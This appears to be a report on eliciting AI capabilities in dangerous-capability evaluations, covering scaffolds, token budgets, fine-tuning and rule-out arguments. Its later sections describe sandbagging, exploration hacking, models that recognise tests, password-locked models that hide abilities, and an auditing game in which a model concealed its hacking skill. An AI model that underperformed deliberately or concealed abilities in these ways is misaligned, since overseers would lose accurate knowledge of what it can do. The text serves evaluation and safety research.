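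The resulting claim is that expected harm stays below a threshold. It mixes the two standards, because each attacker searches for the worst case within a budget while the developer averages over all attackers. This seems sensible for a public service, but it depends heavily on estimates of how determined people are. It also assumes that attackers don't share what they find. If an expert posts a working trick online, a novice can use it to get in five minutes a result that took the red team a month.

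Clymer and colleagues respond to this by having the developer keep searching after release, pay for reported tricks and correct the system within, say, a month of seeing the risk rise. The developer also has to show that risk would stay below the threshold during that month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. This month corresponds to Christiano's delay $k$, and the claim is sound only if little irreparable damage can happen before the correction. A developer that has published its model's weights can't make this correction because, as Goemans and colleagues note, people can copy and redistribute the model and nobody can effectively take it offline. A published model's safeguards may be gone within days and the delay never ends, so a developer worried about irreversible harm has to make the rule-out claim instead and include retraining in the allowed set.

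## How do evaluators bring out a model's best performance, and how much do they miss?

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance an evaluation obtained and the best it could have obtained within the allowed set. Researchers can't measure this gap directly because the true best is unknown, so they can only compare a weaker attempt with a stronger one. If a model solves 30% of a set of tasks with a plain prompt and 50% after a week's work on better tools, the plain prompt missed at least 20 percentage points, and the model's best may be higher still. This assumes that the 20-point gain is real, but most methods that raise a score can also inflate it.

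METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI agents, published a procedure for raising scores without inflating them. The evaluator divides the tasks into a development set and a test set. On the development set, they run the agent, read the failures, fix what they can and run it again. They stop once they have fixed every major type of failure, or the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. They then run the test set, where they fix only failures that a little more work would remove from any set of tasks, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, and rerun the affected tasks. If the model reasoned wrongly about a difficult concept, the failure stands. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the fixes work only for the tasks they were developed on. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation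 this way.

### Choosing tasks and removing refusals

If an evaluation's tasks are too easy, better elicitation cannot show the full extent of a model's abilities. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its set of narrow cybersecurity exercises, even with a small budget. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, so the set could not show how well either model would do on longer ones.

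Developers testing for a particular danger often choose tasks by working backwards from it. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report, describes experts naming a skill that most people lack and would need to cause a severe harm, such as laboratory technique, and evaluators testing whether the model can supply it. This takes a lot of the experts' time, and, as with any proxy task, the result's usefulness depends on how well they chose the skill.

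A published task can inflate the score if its solution was in the model's training data. But METR wants evaluators to have specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim passages from a known solution, before they discard a high score. Otherwise a developer could make a model look less dangerous by discarding its successes.

Refusals have the opposite effect. METR groups them with bugs, false claims of inability ("I can't use the internet"), and the habit of doing half a task and suggesting that someone else finish it. An evaluator who uses a helpful-only model avoids most of this. The Frontier Model Forum supports testing such models because even attackers with few resources can currently get past refusals with known tricks or basic retraining. The drawbacks are that the developer has to make and guard an extra model, and that the resulting score overstates what an ordinary customer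 could get from the finished product.

### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

A *scaffold* is the program that runs a model as an agent. It passes the model's requests to tools such as a command line or a web browser, returns the results and ends the run. Google's Project Naptime is the best-known early demonstration that scaffolds matter. Meta had published CyberSecEval 2 in 2024, a benchmark that gave a model the whole source file of a small program. The model had to reply with only an input that would exploit or crash the program, without any reasoning. Models scored poorly, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence in their present state.

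Glazunov and Brand (2024), two security researchers at Google, thought this format made the tasks unrealistically hard. They gave models room to reason, a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and automatic checking of each proposed solution, with up to 16 steps per run. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer-overflow tasks and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder set of memory-corruption tasks. A buffer overflow involves writing past the end of a block of memory.

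These headline figures reflect several changes at once. The original scores came from one try per task and the new ones from up to 20. For the memory-corruption tasks, Glazunov and Brand also added a tool that makes memory errors crash the program reliably, so that the scorer would detect them. We can use their GPT-4 Turbo results on those tasks to roughly separate the effects of these changes.

| Set-up | 1 try | 20 tries |
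|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.16 | not reported |
| Original prompt, better crash detection | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Naptime, better crash detection | 0.36 | 0.76 |

On a single try, better crash detection doubled the score, while the scaffold added only 0.04. With 20 tries, the scaffold added 0.34. The scaffold mattered much more on the buffer-overflow tasks, where it raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.02 to 0.71 on one try. With the original prompt, the score reached only 0.20 even with 20 tries.

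Some of the improvement came from a flaw in the benchmark. Many of the memory-corruption programs contained a check that crashed on unexpected characters, which gave models an unintended easy solution. With the check removed, the score of 0.76 fell to 0.55, and the scaffold's advantage at 20 tries fell from 0.34 to 0.23. An agent that searches harder for a solution also finds more of the test's flaws, so evaluators need to read successful runs as well as failed ones.

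The wording of the prompt also mattered. The original prompt left out that the buffer-overflow program contained a vulnerability, and Glazunov and Brand at first kept it that way. When they added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 tries rose from 0.26 to 0.72. Such a sentence is easy to add, but attackers have no guarantee that a real program contains a usable flaw, and a prompt can inflate the result if it supplies something they would have had to work out.

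*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a more recent comparison that covers ordinary assistant work. It tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning, with three attempts at each question. The first scaffold, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater who reviews progress, all played by the same model. The third has the model write a full plan before it uses any tools. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

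That 28-point difference is uncertain. ReAct had a different web tool and no text editor, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loop from that of the tools. A software fault also destroyed some of the runs with the more elaborate scaffolds. The 28-point figure excludes those runs, and counting them as failures cuts the difference to 14 points. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, and a scaffold that makes a model plan may help less when the model already plans on its own.

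More structure did not always help. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model in the study, got 22.6% of the easier questions right when it had to plan first, about 23 points below its score with its best scaffold. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a plan written in advance was the most accurate combination, at 86%, and the cheapest, at $0.23 per correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with three roles cost the most per correct answer, at $1.20.

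METR has found much smaller effects. Critics had suggested that its simple scaffolds understated what models could do, given the effort that Anthropic and OpenAI put into their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these agents with METR's scaffolds by *time horizon*, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to allow for chance, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of samples, so neither had a clear advantage. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's own scaffold in only 14.5%. The products may have lost some of their advantage because they are designed to work with a person at the keyboard. GPT-5 often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was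 present.

These results are reasonably consistent if elicitation helps mainly by removing obstacles. CyberSecEval 2 had forbidden reasoning and given models no way to test ideas, so there was much room for improvement. METR's simple agents could already reason, run commands and see the output, and a more polished scaffold added little. Tools also help only models that can use them. In the Naptime experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on buffer overflows after 20 tries with the original prompt and 0.21 with the full set of tools.

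### Token budgets and capability curves

Models read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and evaluators usually cap the number an agent may use. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of raising this cap. In the main experiment at AISI, they ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. Earlier data from two cybersecurity benchmarks brought the totals to 12 models and seven benchmarks. When a run grew too long for the model's context window, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary.

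The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the largest in common use to the largest tested. The last column gives each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, which puts the benchmarks on the same scale.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
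| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues report a gain of 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath, but the set had only 12 tasks, so the gain amounts to about one and a half tasks. Comparing it with the 0.3-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro also exaggerates the difference, because the token budget grew tenfold on FrontierMath and did not quite double on SWE-Bench Pro. The raw gain is misleading for TerminalBench too, where 1.3 points came from only 37% more tokens. For the same proportional increase in tokens, its score was rising almost as fast as FrontierMath's.

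Software tasks benefit from more tokens when budgets are low. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same line of work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. SWE-Bench Pro's usual budget of up to 16 million tokens is already enough to get most of that gain.

A capability curve shows all this better than a single score. For each number of tokens $t$, it gives the share of runs that had produced a correct answer by the time they had used $t$:

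$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

where $N$ is the number of runs, $s_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ever succeeded and 0 otherwise, $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens it had used when it first did so, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds. An evaluator can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs by counting every unfinished run as a failure at each smaller budget. The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so equal steps to the right multiply the budget by equal amounts.

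The right-hand end of the curve matters most. A run that used up its tokens counts as a failure even if it would have succeeded an hour later. If successes were still arriving when the evaluator stopped, more would probably have followed, and the last score is a lower bound on what the model can do. To measure how fast a curve is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues use the slope over the last doubling of the budget,

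$$g = \frac{S(\text{cap}) - S(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

and call remaining growth weak if it is below one point per tenfold increase. All six models were above that level on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were above it at 50 million. On HealthBench all six had levelled off within the usual budget.

A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test's rules can flatten it. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model gave essentially the same answer three times in a row, so a run that stopped at 5 million tokens could not go on to succeed at 20 million. When models received no feedback, more than 92% of runs ended this way on every benchmark except TerminalBench. A scaffold that pushed the model towards a new approach might have produced better results. The flat end of the curve shows that performance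 had little room to improve under this set-up, so McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a conservative lower bound.

Performance has risen most steadily with compute in cybersecurity. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on two simulated networks and found that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute, with no levelling off. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points, so each further point takes more compute than the last. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. A single run is therefore still fairly inexpensive, but a good estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each,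 which raises the total cost. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluation capped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

AISI warns that this pattern may not hold outside cybersecurity, and METR's results support the warning. When METR raised the token budget of Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the time horizon barely changed.

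### Why a fixed budget can understate newer models

Suppose a task takes at least 20 million tokens and the cap is 10 million. An older model that would fail at any budget scores zero, and so does a newer model that would succeed at 20 million, so the test shows no progress between them.

This happens often because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 cybersecurity tasks of its own, AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. An hour's work takes an agent millions of tokens, and a week's work can take billions. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks, the ones that separate the newest models from older ones. Older models also tended to lose track of the task or fail to recover from a mistake, so extra tokens helped them little.

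The token budget had a large effect on AISI's estimates of the time horizon, which it defined more strictly as the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The best models' horizon on cybersecurity tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure appears to be an extrapolation, since AISI gives 12 hours as the maximum length of its tasks. For models released over the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives this as a doubling every 40 to 50 days instead of every 67 to 91. A policymaker estimating when models will reach a dangerous level would therefore get quite different answers depending on the token budget.

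A token cap lowers newer models' scores more than older models' on some tests, but not all. Newer models solved tasks with fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues measured this, which helps them when the budget is small. On SWE-Bench Pro, model generations showed no clear pattern in where scores levelled off as the budget grew. The risk that a cap will hide what a model can do is greatest for long tasks on which an agent can check its own progress, such as breaking into a network. Many of the capabilities that worry evaluators involve tasks like these.

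### Repeated tries, feedback and choosing the answer

Evaluators can run a model on a task several times and credit it if any run succeeds (the pass@k score), or let it submit several answers within one run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run. In half the runs, they told the model only that its answer had been saved. In the other half, they told it whether the answer was correct, and it could keep trying until it submitted a correct one.

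Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Submitting more answers added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. But someone who asks a model an expert question because they don't know the answer couldn't tell it that its first eleven attempts were wrong. Such feedback can also make a model appear to know things it doesn't. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that knows nothing will be right by the fourth try, and McFadyen and colleagues had removed such questions from the exam.

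In other work, the feedback is realistic, since a programmer can run the tests and a hacker can see whether an attack worked. If the claim is about what an attacker could achieve, leaving out feedback the attacker would have makes the model look safer than it is. Feedback mattered less on SWE-Bench Pro, where users often have tests to run (16.0 points against 12.7).

Even the runs without feedback had some help from the answer key, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. A user who doesn't know which answer is right would probably take the last one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the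 loss on some benchmarks, and this is closer to what a user could do.

Splitting a token budget among several runs helps much more on some tasks than on others. At the largest budget, using ten runs instead of one raised the average score from 0.42 to 0.61 on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 0.63 to 0.65 on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did worse with ten runs. An evaluator who always divides the budget the same way will therefore underestimate what models can do on some tasks.

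### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, can teach a model to follow instructions and use tools, and it accounts for one of the largest measured gains. METR (2024) tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering hard questions. With the same simple scaffold, the raw model solved 5% of the tasks, and the further-trained version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step, from which a second model, trained on nearly 9,000 human ratings, chose the best. These changes raised the score to 38%, an increase that could be due to chance.

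An evaluator who tests a raw model, or one with only rough training, may therefore miss most of what it can do. Once a developer has trained the model competently, outsiders seem to find it harder to improve its performance much. METR was cautious about this conclusion because it had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably made OpenAI's training look more effective than it was. METR's later improvements might also have been larger with full access to the model's weights, or on dangerous skills that OpenAI had not already trained for.

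Further training costs more than a new prompt and is more likely to inflate the score, because a model trained on solutions to the test tasks can repeat them without having the skill being tested. Training without those solutions can also teach a skill that the original model lacked, which inflates the score if the claim's allowed methods exclude retraining.

### How much effort is enough

Published estimates of the gain from better elicitation range from nothing measurable to very large. Starace cites a 2025 estimate by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. METR, by contrast, found no measurable gain from using Claude Code instead of ReAct, and an inconclusive gain of 8 points on GPT-4. No single correction could cover all of these results. Adding 10 points to every score would be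 far too little for a test that forbids reasoning and too much for medical questions on which models' scores have levelled off.

One way to choose a budget is to use Irregular's *cost per success*, the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that worked. With a tiny budget, almost nothing succeeds and the figure is very high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular recommend looking for the budget where it is lowest. That suits a buyer who wants work done cheaply, but the budget may be too small when testing for danger. Larger budgets still produce more successes, and a government or criminal group may be willing to pay the higher cost. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to match the effort to what the relevant attackers would realistically invest is better suited to these tests.

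For the longest tasks, evaluators may be able to afford only one run. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. This cost about $1,000, nearly all of it for repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Developing the app cost $25. Another experiment, in which Claude agents wrote a compiler, cost about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a few such runs are enough to show the best an agent can do, and that people should help it past obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a check for robots. The app-building agent needed help once, when it forgot where some credentials were stored. Such help can inflate the result if the obstacle was part of the job, so Kapoor and colleagues ask evaluators to record every intervention.

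However hard evaluators search, users may find better elicitation methods after a model's release. Some developers therefore leave a margin below the level they consider dangerous, or treat a result as valid only for a limited time. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and recommends that another team later try to do so. If that team succeeds, the difference between its score and the original directly measures part of what the first evaluation missed.

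## When does a failed search show that a dangerous capability is absent?

Suppose a model fails every version of a dangerous task, even though the evaluators gave it good tools, a large token budget and weeks of their own work. The developer would like to conclude that the model can't do the task. Getting from "we could not make it do this" to "it cannot do this" takes several premises:

1. A model able to do the dangerous task would also be able to do the test tasks.
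2. The evaluators searched at least as well as anyone who will try to get the dangerous behaviour out of the model.
3. Nothing the model encounters in use will bring out an ability that stayed hidden in the test.
4. The model, its tools and the people with access to it will stay much as they were during the test.

If any of these is false, a model can fail the test and still do the harm. Badly chosen proxy tasks invalidate the argument, however hard the evaluators search. If the tasks are well chosen, the argument depends on whether the search has to outdo a person or the model itself.

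### Outdoing attackers and outdoing the model

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer (2025) distinguishes *human-bounding* from *generalization-bounding* elicitation. In human-bounding elicitation, a red team stands in for the people who might misuse the model and tries to get at least as much out of it as they could. In generalization-bounding elicitation, evaluators prompt or train the model until it performs at least as dangerously as it might if some input in deployment unlocked behaviour that ordinary tests had not. For instance, a model might write poor attack code in an exercise but much better code inside a real company's network, even with no attacker helping it.

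Whether a red team outdoes the attackers depends mostly on labour and skill. Clymer gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, who outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and are probably more skilled on average.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, are sceptical of most rule-out claims but accept, in principle, those based on evaluators eliciting more from a model than attackers could. This works only while attackers lack the evaluators' advantages. Someone who steals the weights can also retrain the model, so a claim about what attackers can elicit depends partly on the developer's computer security. Barnett and Thiergart judged in 2024 that a determined state could steal the weights of leading models. Evaluators may also be unable to match a state's experts, or even to know how good they are, because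 that information is secret. A state might not bother to elicit much from a model that is no better than its own staff, but it would have a reason to if the model made attacks much cheaper or allowed them on a new scale.

The comparison with attackers also assumes a fixed deployment. Once a model is in use, other people invent better scaffolds and training methods, and no red team can match everything the research community will discover over the next few years. Redwood Research addresses this by treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and repeating the test in each. When researchers publish a new technique, the red team can use it as easily as a lone attacker can, so the team keeps its advantage. This works only if the developer still controls the model and can respond to a bad result.

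Whether evaluators have outdone the model is harder to assess because there is nobody to compare them with. They have to consider why a model might do worse in a test than in use. Clymer lists three reasons: sandbagging, a reluctance to do harm that survives helpful-only training, and imitation of people. Imitation is the least obvious. If evaluators ask a model to disguise its internal activity from a monitor, it may answer as a person would answer such an odd request, even though it could have worked out how to do so.

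### Can tests set an upper limit on capability?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failed search can't show that a dangerous capability is absent. A success shows that a model has at least a certain ability, but evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they elicited the best it can do. Their example is the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's buffer-overflow score in Project Naptime. A model may also learn during the task. If it has most of the skills that an attack needs, it might pick up the missing one from documents it reads, and testing each skill separately would not reveal this.

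Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is much worse for a misaligned system acting on its own than for misuse, because such a system might use abilities that its evaluators never found. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the dangerous task, but this requires examples of the task done well, which don't exist for an attack that no human has thought of. They conclude that these limits will remain as long as evaluators infer ability from behaviour, and that developers should not rely mainly on evaluations to ensure safety.

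If an upper limit has to be certain, this is clearly right. But Barnett and Thiergart also say that a failure to elicit a capability is not, by itself, strong evidence of its absence, and that depends on the search. Let $d$ be the probability that the search would have found the capability if the model had it. If a model without the capability never passes, then a failed search changes the odds that the model has it by

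$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times (1-d).$$

Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 20% chance that a model can do some dangerous task. If their search had a 90% chance of finding the ability in a model that has it, its failure lowers the probability to about 2.4%. If the search had only a 50% chance, the probability is still about 11%. Most decisions need only a probabilistic limit of this kind, just as regulators approve bridges and medicines without proof that nothing can go wrong.

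The difficulty is knowing $d$. In CyberSecEval 2, Meta's researchers drew a confident conclusion from the original prompt, which turned out to be a very poor way of finding the ability. Evaluators also cannot make $d$ as high as they like by repeating the search, because the repetitions may all miss the ability for the same reason. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model with the ability would conceal it from every method the evaluators have. Then $d$ cannot exceed 95%, and in the example above, no number of failed searches brings the probability that the model has the ability below about 1.2%. That probability might be acceptable if the model could help with petty fraud, but hardly if it could help start a pandemic.

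Another reply is to use a safety margin. Redwood Research accepts that elicitation will be imprecise and argues that a developer can allow for this by requiring a score some way below the dangerous level. But the margin has to be larger than the likely error, and a margin of 20 points would have been too small to cover a gain like Naptime's.

Barnett and Thiergart also object that margins depend on advance warning. Developers hope that a model will show easier "precursor" skills long enough before the dangerous ones for regular tests to catch it in between. But the gap may be shorter than the time between tests, or the same improvement may produce both sets of skills at once. More frequent testing helps if the gap is short, but not if the skills appear together. Even then, a developer worried about misuse can test the finished model and decide not to release it. If the worry is that the model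 will cause harm by itself, the danger may begin during training or internal use, before the final test.

These replies seem good enough for claims about misuse by people with modest resources, provided that the developer keeps control of the weights and continues testing. In that case, the evaluators can compare themselves with the attackers and act on what they find. For a capable model that might be hiding its abilities, the argument depends almost entirely on how likely concealment is and whether anything can undo it.

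### Removing a model's reasons to underperform

Helpful-only training that includes a few dangerous tasks should remove underperformance caused by a general reluctance to do harm, because the model will show that reluctance on many requests. Sandbagging may be more selective. If a model underperformed only on the test that decides its release, helpful-only training would have almost nothing to correct.

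According to Redwood Research, a model that sandbags on only a few tasks may get scores that look odd beside its other results, while one that sandbags on many has to keep doing so despite a large staff of engineers trying to improve it. But this helps evaluators only where they know roughly what score to expect. Nobody has a good idea of how well a given model should be able to fool a monitor that reads its internal activity, so a low score on that task would not look suspicious.

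Clymer thought in early 2025 that models were barely able to think of sandbagging as a strategy, and that developers could rely on this. That argument is much weaker now. At the end of the same year, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) noted that leading models could already recognise tests, behave differently in them and imitate the scores of weaker models. Developers can instead look for direct evidence of sandbagging. When METR evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI, it had an AI system read the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the result as one ground for thinking that sandbagging was unlikely. The other was OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading. However, a model may not write down its reasons, and outsiders have to trust the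 developer's answers.

If nobody can show that sandbagging is unlikely, evaluators can try to train it away by fine-tuning the model on tasks like those in the test. One reason to expect this to work is that "do not sandbag" is a simple change. Developers can remove a model's refusals with very few examples, and deliberate failure may be no harder to remove.

The training works only if the model sandbags on the training tasks as well as on the test. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who uses five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only when asked to collude with another AI, and that task is in the test set, the training won't correct the sandbagging. The training signal also has to penalise underperformance. A human demonstration can't show a model how to do something better than the human can, and an agent may do best with methods no person would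 use. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, because it rewards good results. But a model could defeat it by never trying a successful approach, which would leave nothing to reward. This is called *exploration hacking*, and an overseer who can guess the approach may be able to overcome it by telling the model to try it.

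### Experiments with hidden abilities

Researchers have tested elicitation on models that they trained to hide an ability. Because they know the ability is there, they can see how often a method finds it, which gives a rough estimate of $d$. In a *password-locked* model, the ability appears only when the prompt contains a certain string of characters. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a *circuit-broken* model as a password-locked model with additional training that makes its internal representations, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing.

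Mahran (2026) summarises the early results in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting was enough to recover hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, even with circuit-broken models. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Also in 2025, Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. Noise makes a normal model perform worse, but models instructed to underperform often improved, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the ability.

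The researchers in these studies knew which models were hiding capabilities. Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, ran a game in which the evaluators did not know. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Cedar, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on a wide range of tasks unless it was given a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and only when the list of available tools had its usual four-space indentation. Two of the three models that didn't sandbag had distracting habits, such as switching language in the middle of an argument.

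The evaluators first had 160 person-hours and were not allowed to train the models. They classified one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and reported that only Cedar was fit to deploy. One of the honest models was a copy of the small Llama model they already had as a trusted reference, padded with layers that did nothing so that it looked larger. Because they expected more of a large model, they mistook its ordinary errors for sabotage.

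With another 80 hours and permission to train, they caught Cedar and cleared one honest model, but wrongly judged Oak honest after correctly suspecting it before. They didn't have time to train Oak on the hacking exercises. Training it on other tasks did not change its hacking score, and they took this as a sign of honesty. When Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on a single successful hacking transcript, its score rose by about 35 percentage points.

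| Method | Recovered the ability | Failed or was unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Locked and circuit-broken models on multiple-choice questions (Hofstätter and colleagues) | Circuit-broken model writing code (Hofstätter and colleagues); Cedar and Oak (Taylor and colleagues) |
| Training on the tested task | A few demonstrations often enough (Greenblatt and colleagues); one enough for Cedar and Oak (Taylor and colleagues) | No failure in these experiments |
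| Training on other tasks | Cedar | Oak |
| Training not to refuse | Some locked models in earlier work | Cedar and Oak |
| Noise in the weights | Models told to underperform, on all 17 combinations of model and benchmark (Tice and colleagues) | Cedar and Oak: larger gains on average where they sandbagged, but not consistently, and usually some gain on other tasks too |

The evaluators' poor record at identifying sandbagging models matters less when the aim is to rule out a dangerous capability. Honest models also improved with training, so improvement was little evidence that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who wants to know whether a model is dangerous doesn't need to know why it scored low, and can train every model on the task and judge it by its score afterwards.

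That score may be too high. Training raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 35 points, but the password restored only 13, so most of the gain must have come from something other than removing the sandbagging. At noughts and crosses, most models scored nearly 100% after one demonstration, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves. Overestimating a capability is safer than underestimating it, although it may lead a developer to restrict a harmless model.

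The success of training on the tested task is encouraging, but it comes from a handful of models in which people had installed the concealment, and two of them, Cedar and Oak, came from the same Llama model. Taylor and colleagues warn that password locks may be easier to break than sandbagging that a model arrives at by its own reasoning, and that for open-ended work such as research there may be no correct demonstration to train on. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that hidden knowledge was fairly easy to extract from earlier test models, and built one that resists prompting and training on unrelated material. An estimate of $d$ from the older models is therefore probably too optimistic.

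### A limit on what answers alone can show

A proof by Mahran from October 2026 shows that no amount of behavioural testing can expose a model that perfectly imitates a weaker one. The theory describes an agent by which inputs it can tell apart. Suppose the inputs are worked solutions to a problem, each with valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer between 0 and 9. A model that misreads 8 as 3 must give the same reply to two solutions that differ only in whether the final answer is 8 or 3. If they need different replies, it will get one wrong, and a tester who tries both will see the error. But a model that can tell whether the reasoning is valid can ignore this and answer exactly like a model that reads only the final digit.

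In symbols, let $P_B(s)$ be what model $B$ perceives of an input $s$, and let $E_B$ be the rule that turns this into a reply, so that its behaviour is $\beta_B(s) = E_B(P_B(s))$. Let $C$ be a weaker model, and suppose that $B$ can tell apart every pair of inputs that $C$ can. Then $B$ can work out what $C$ would perceive by discarding detail, which means that some function $h$ satisfies $P_C(s) = h(P_B(s))$. If $B$ replies by the rule $E_B(x) = E_C(h(x))$, then

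$$\beta_B(s) = E_C\big(h(P_B(s))\big) = E_C\big(P_C(s)\big) = \beta_C(s)$$

for every input. The two models give the same answers to everything, so harder questions and cleverer graders cannot separate them. A pass therefore shows that a model can draw at least the distinctions that the test requires. A failure shows that it lacks one only if the model is *cooperative*, meaning that it passes whenever it is able to. Mahran concludes that a safety case resting on behavioural tests alone has to assume this cooperation.

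The proof needs strong assumptions. The model's reply must depend only on the current input, with no memory of earlier tests, and any randomness counts as part of that input. It also assumes that the model either can tell two inputs apart or can't, with nothing in between. The theorem establishes only that a suitable rule for replying exists. To follow that rule, a real model would have to know how the weaker model behaves, be able to compute the weaker model's replies, and have some tendency to do so. The theory also covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a skill but not sufficient. For example, a program that copies out its input can tell every input from every other but can't do anything useful.

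Given these definitions, the result nearly restates what perfect imitation means. It is still useful because it identifies which weaknesses in a rule-out argument more effort can reduce. Better tools and larger budgets help against poor elicitation but not against perfect imitation. The theorem doesn't cover fine-tuning or noise, because they change the model. This is consistent with the results on Cedar, where prompts failed but a single training example succeeded. A more discerning evaluator can catch an imperfect imitation, and evidence the model doesn't control, such as a log it can't edit, can also help.

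### When models start to pass

A rule-out argument works only if the model fails the test, and the most capable models increasingly pass. When a model passes, the developer has to find a harder test or another kind of evidence, even though passing a proxy task doesn't prove that the danger is real.

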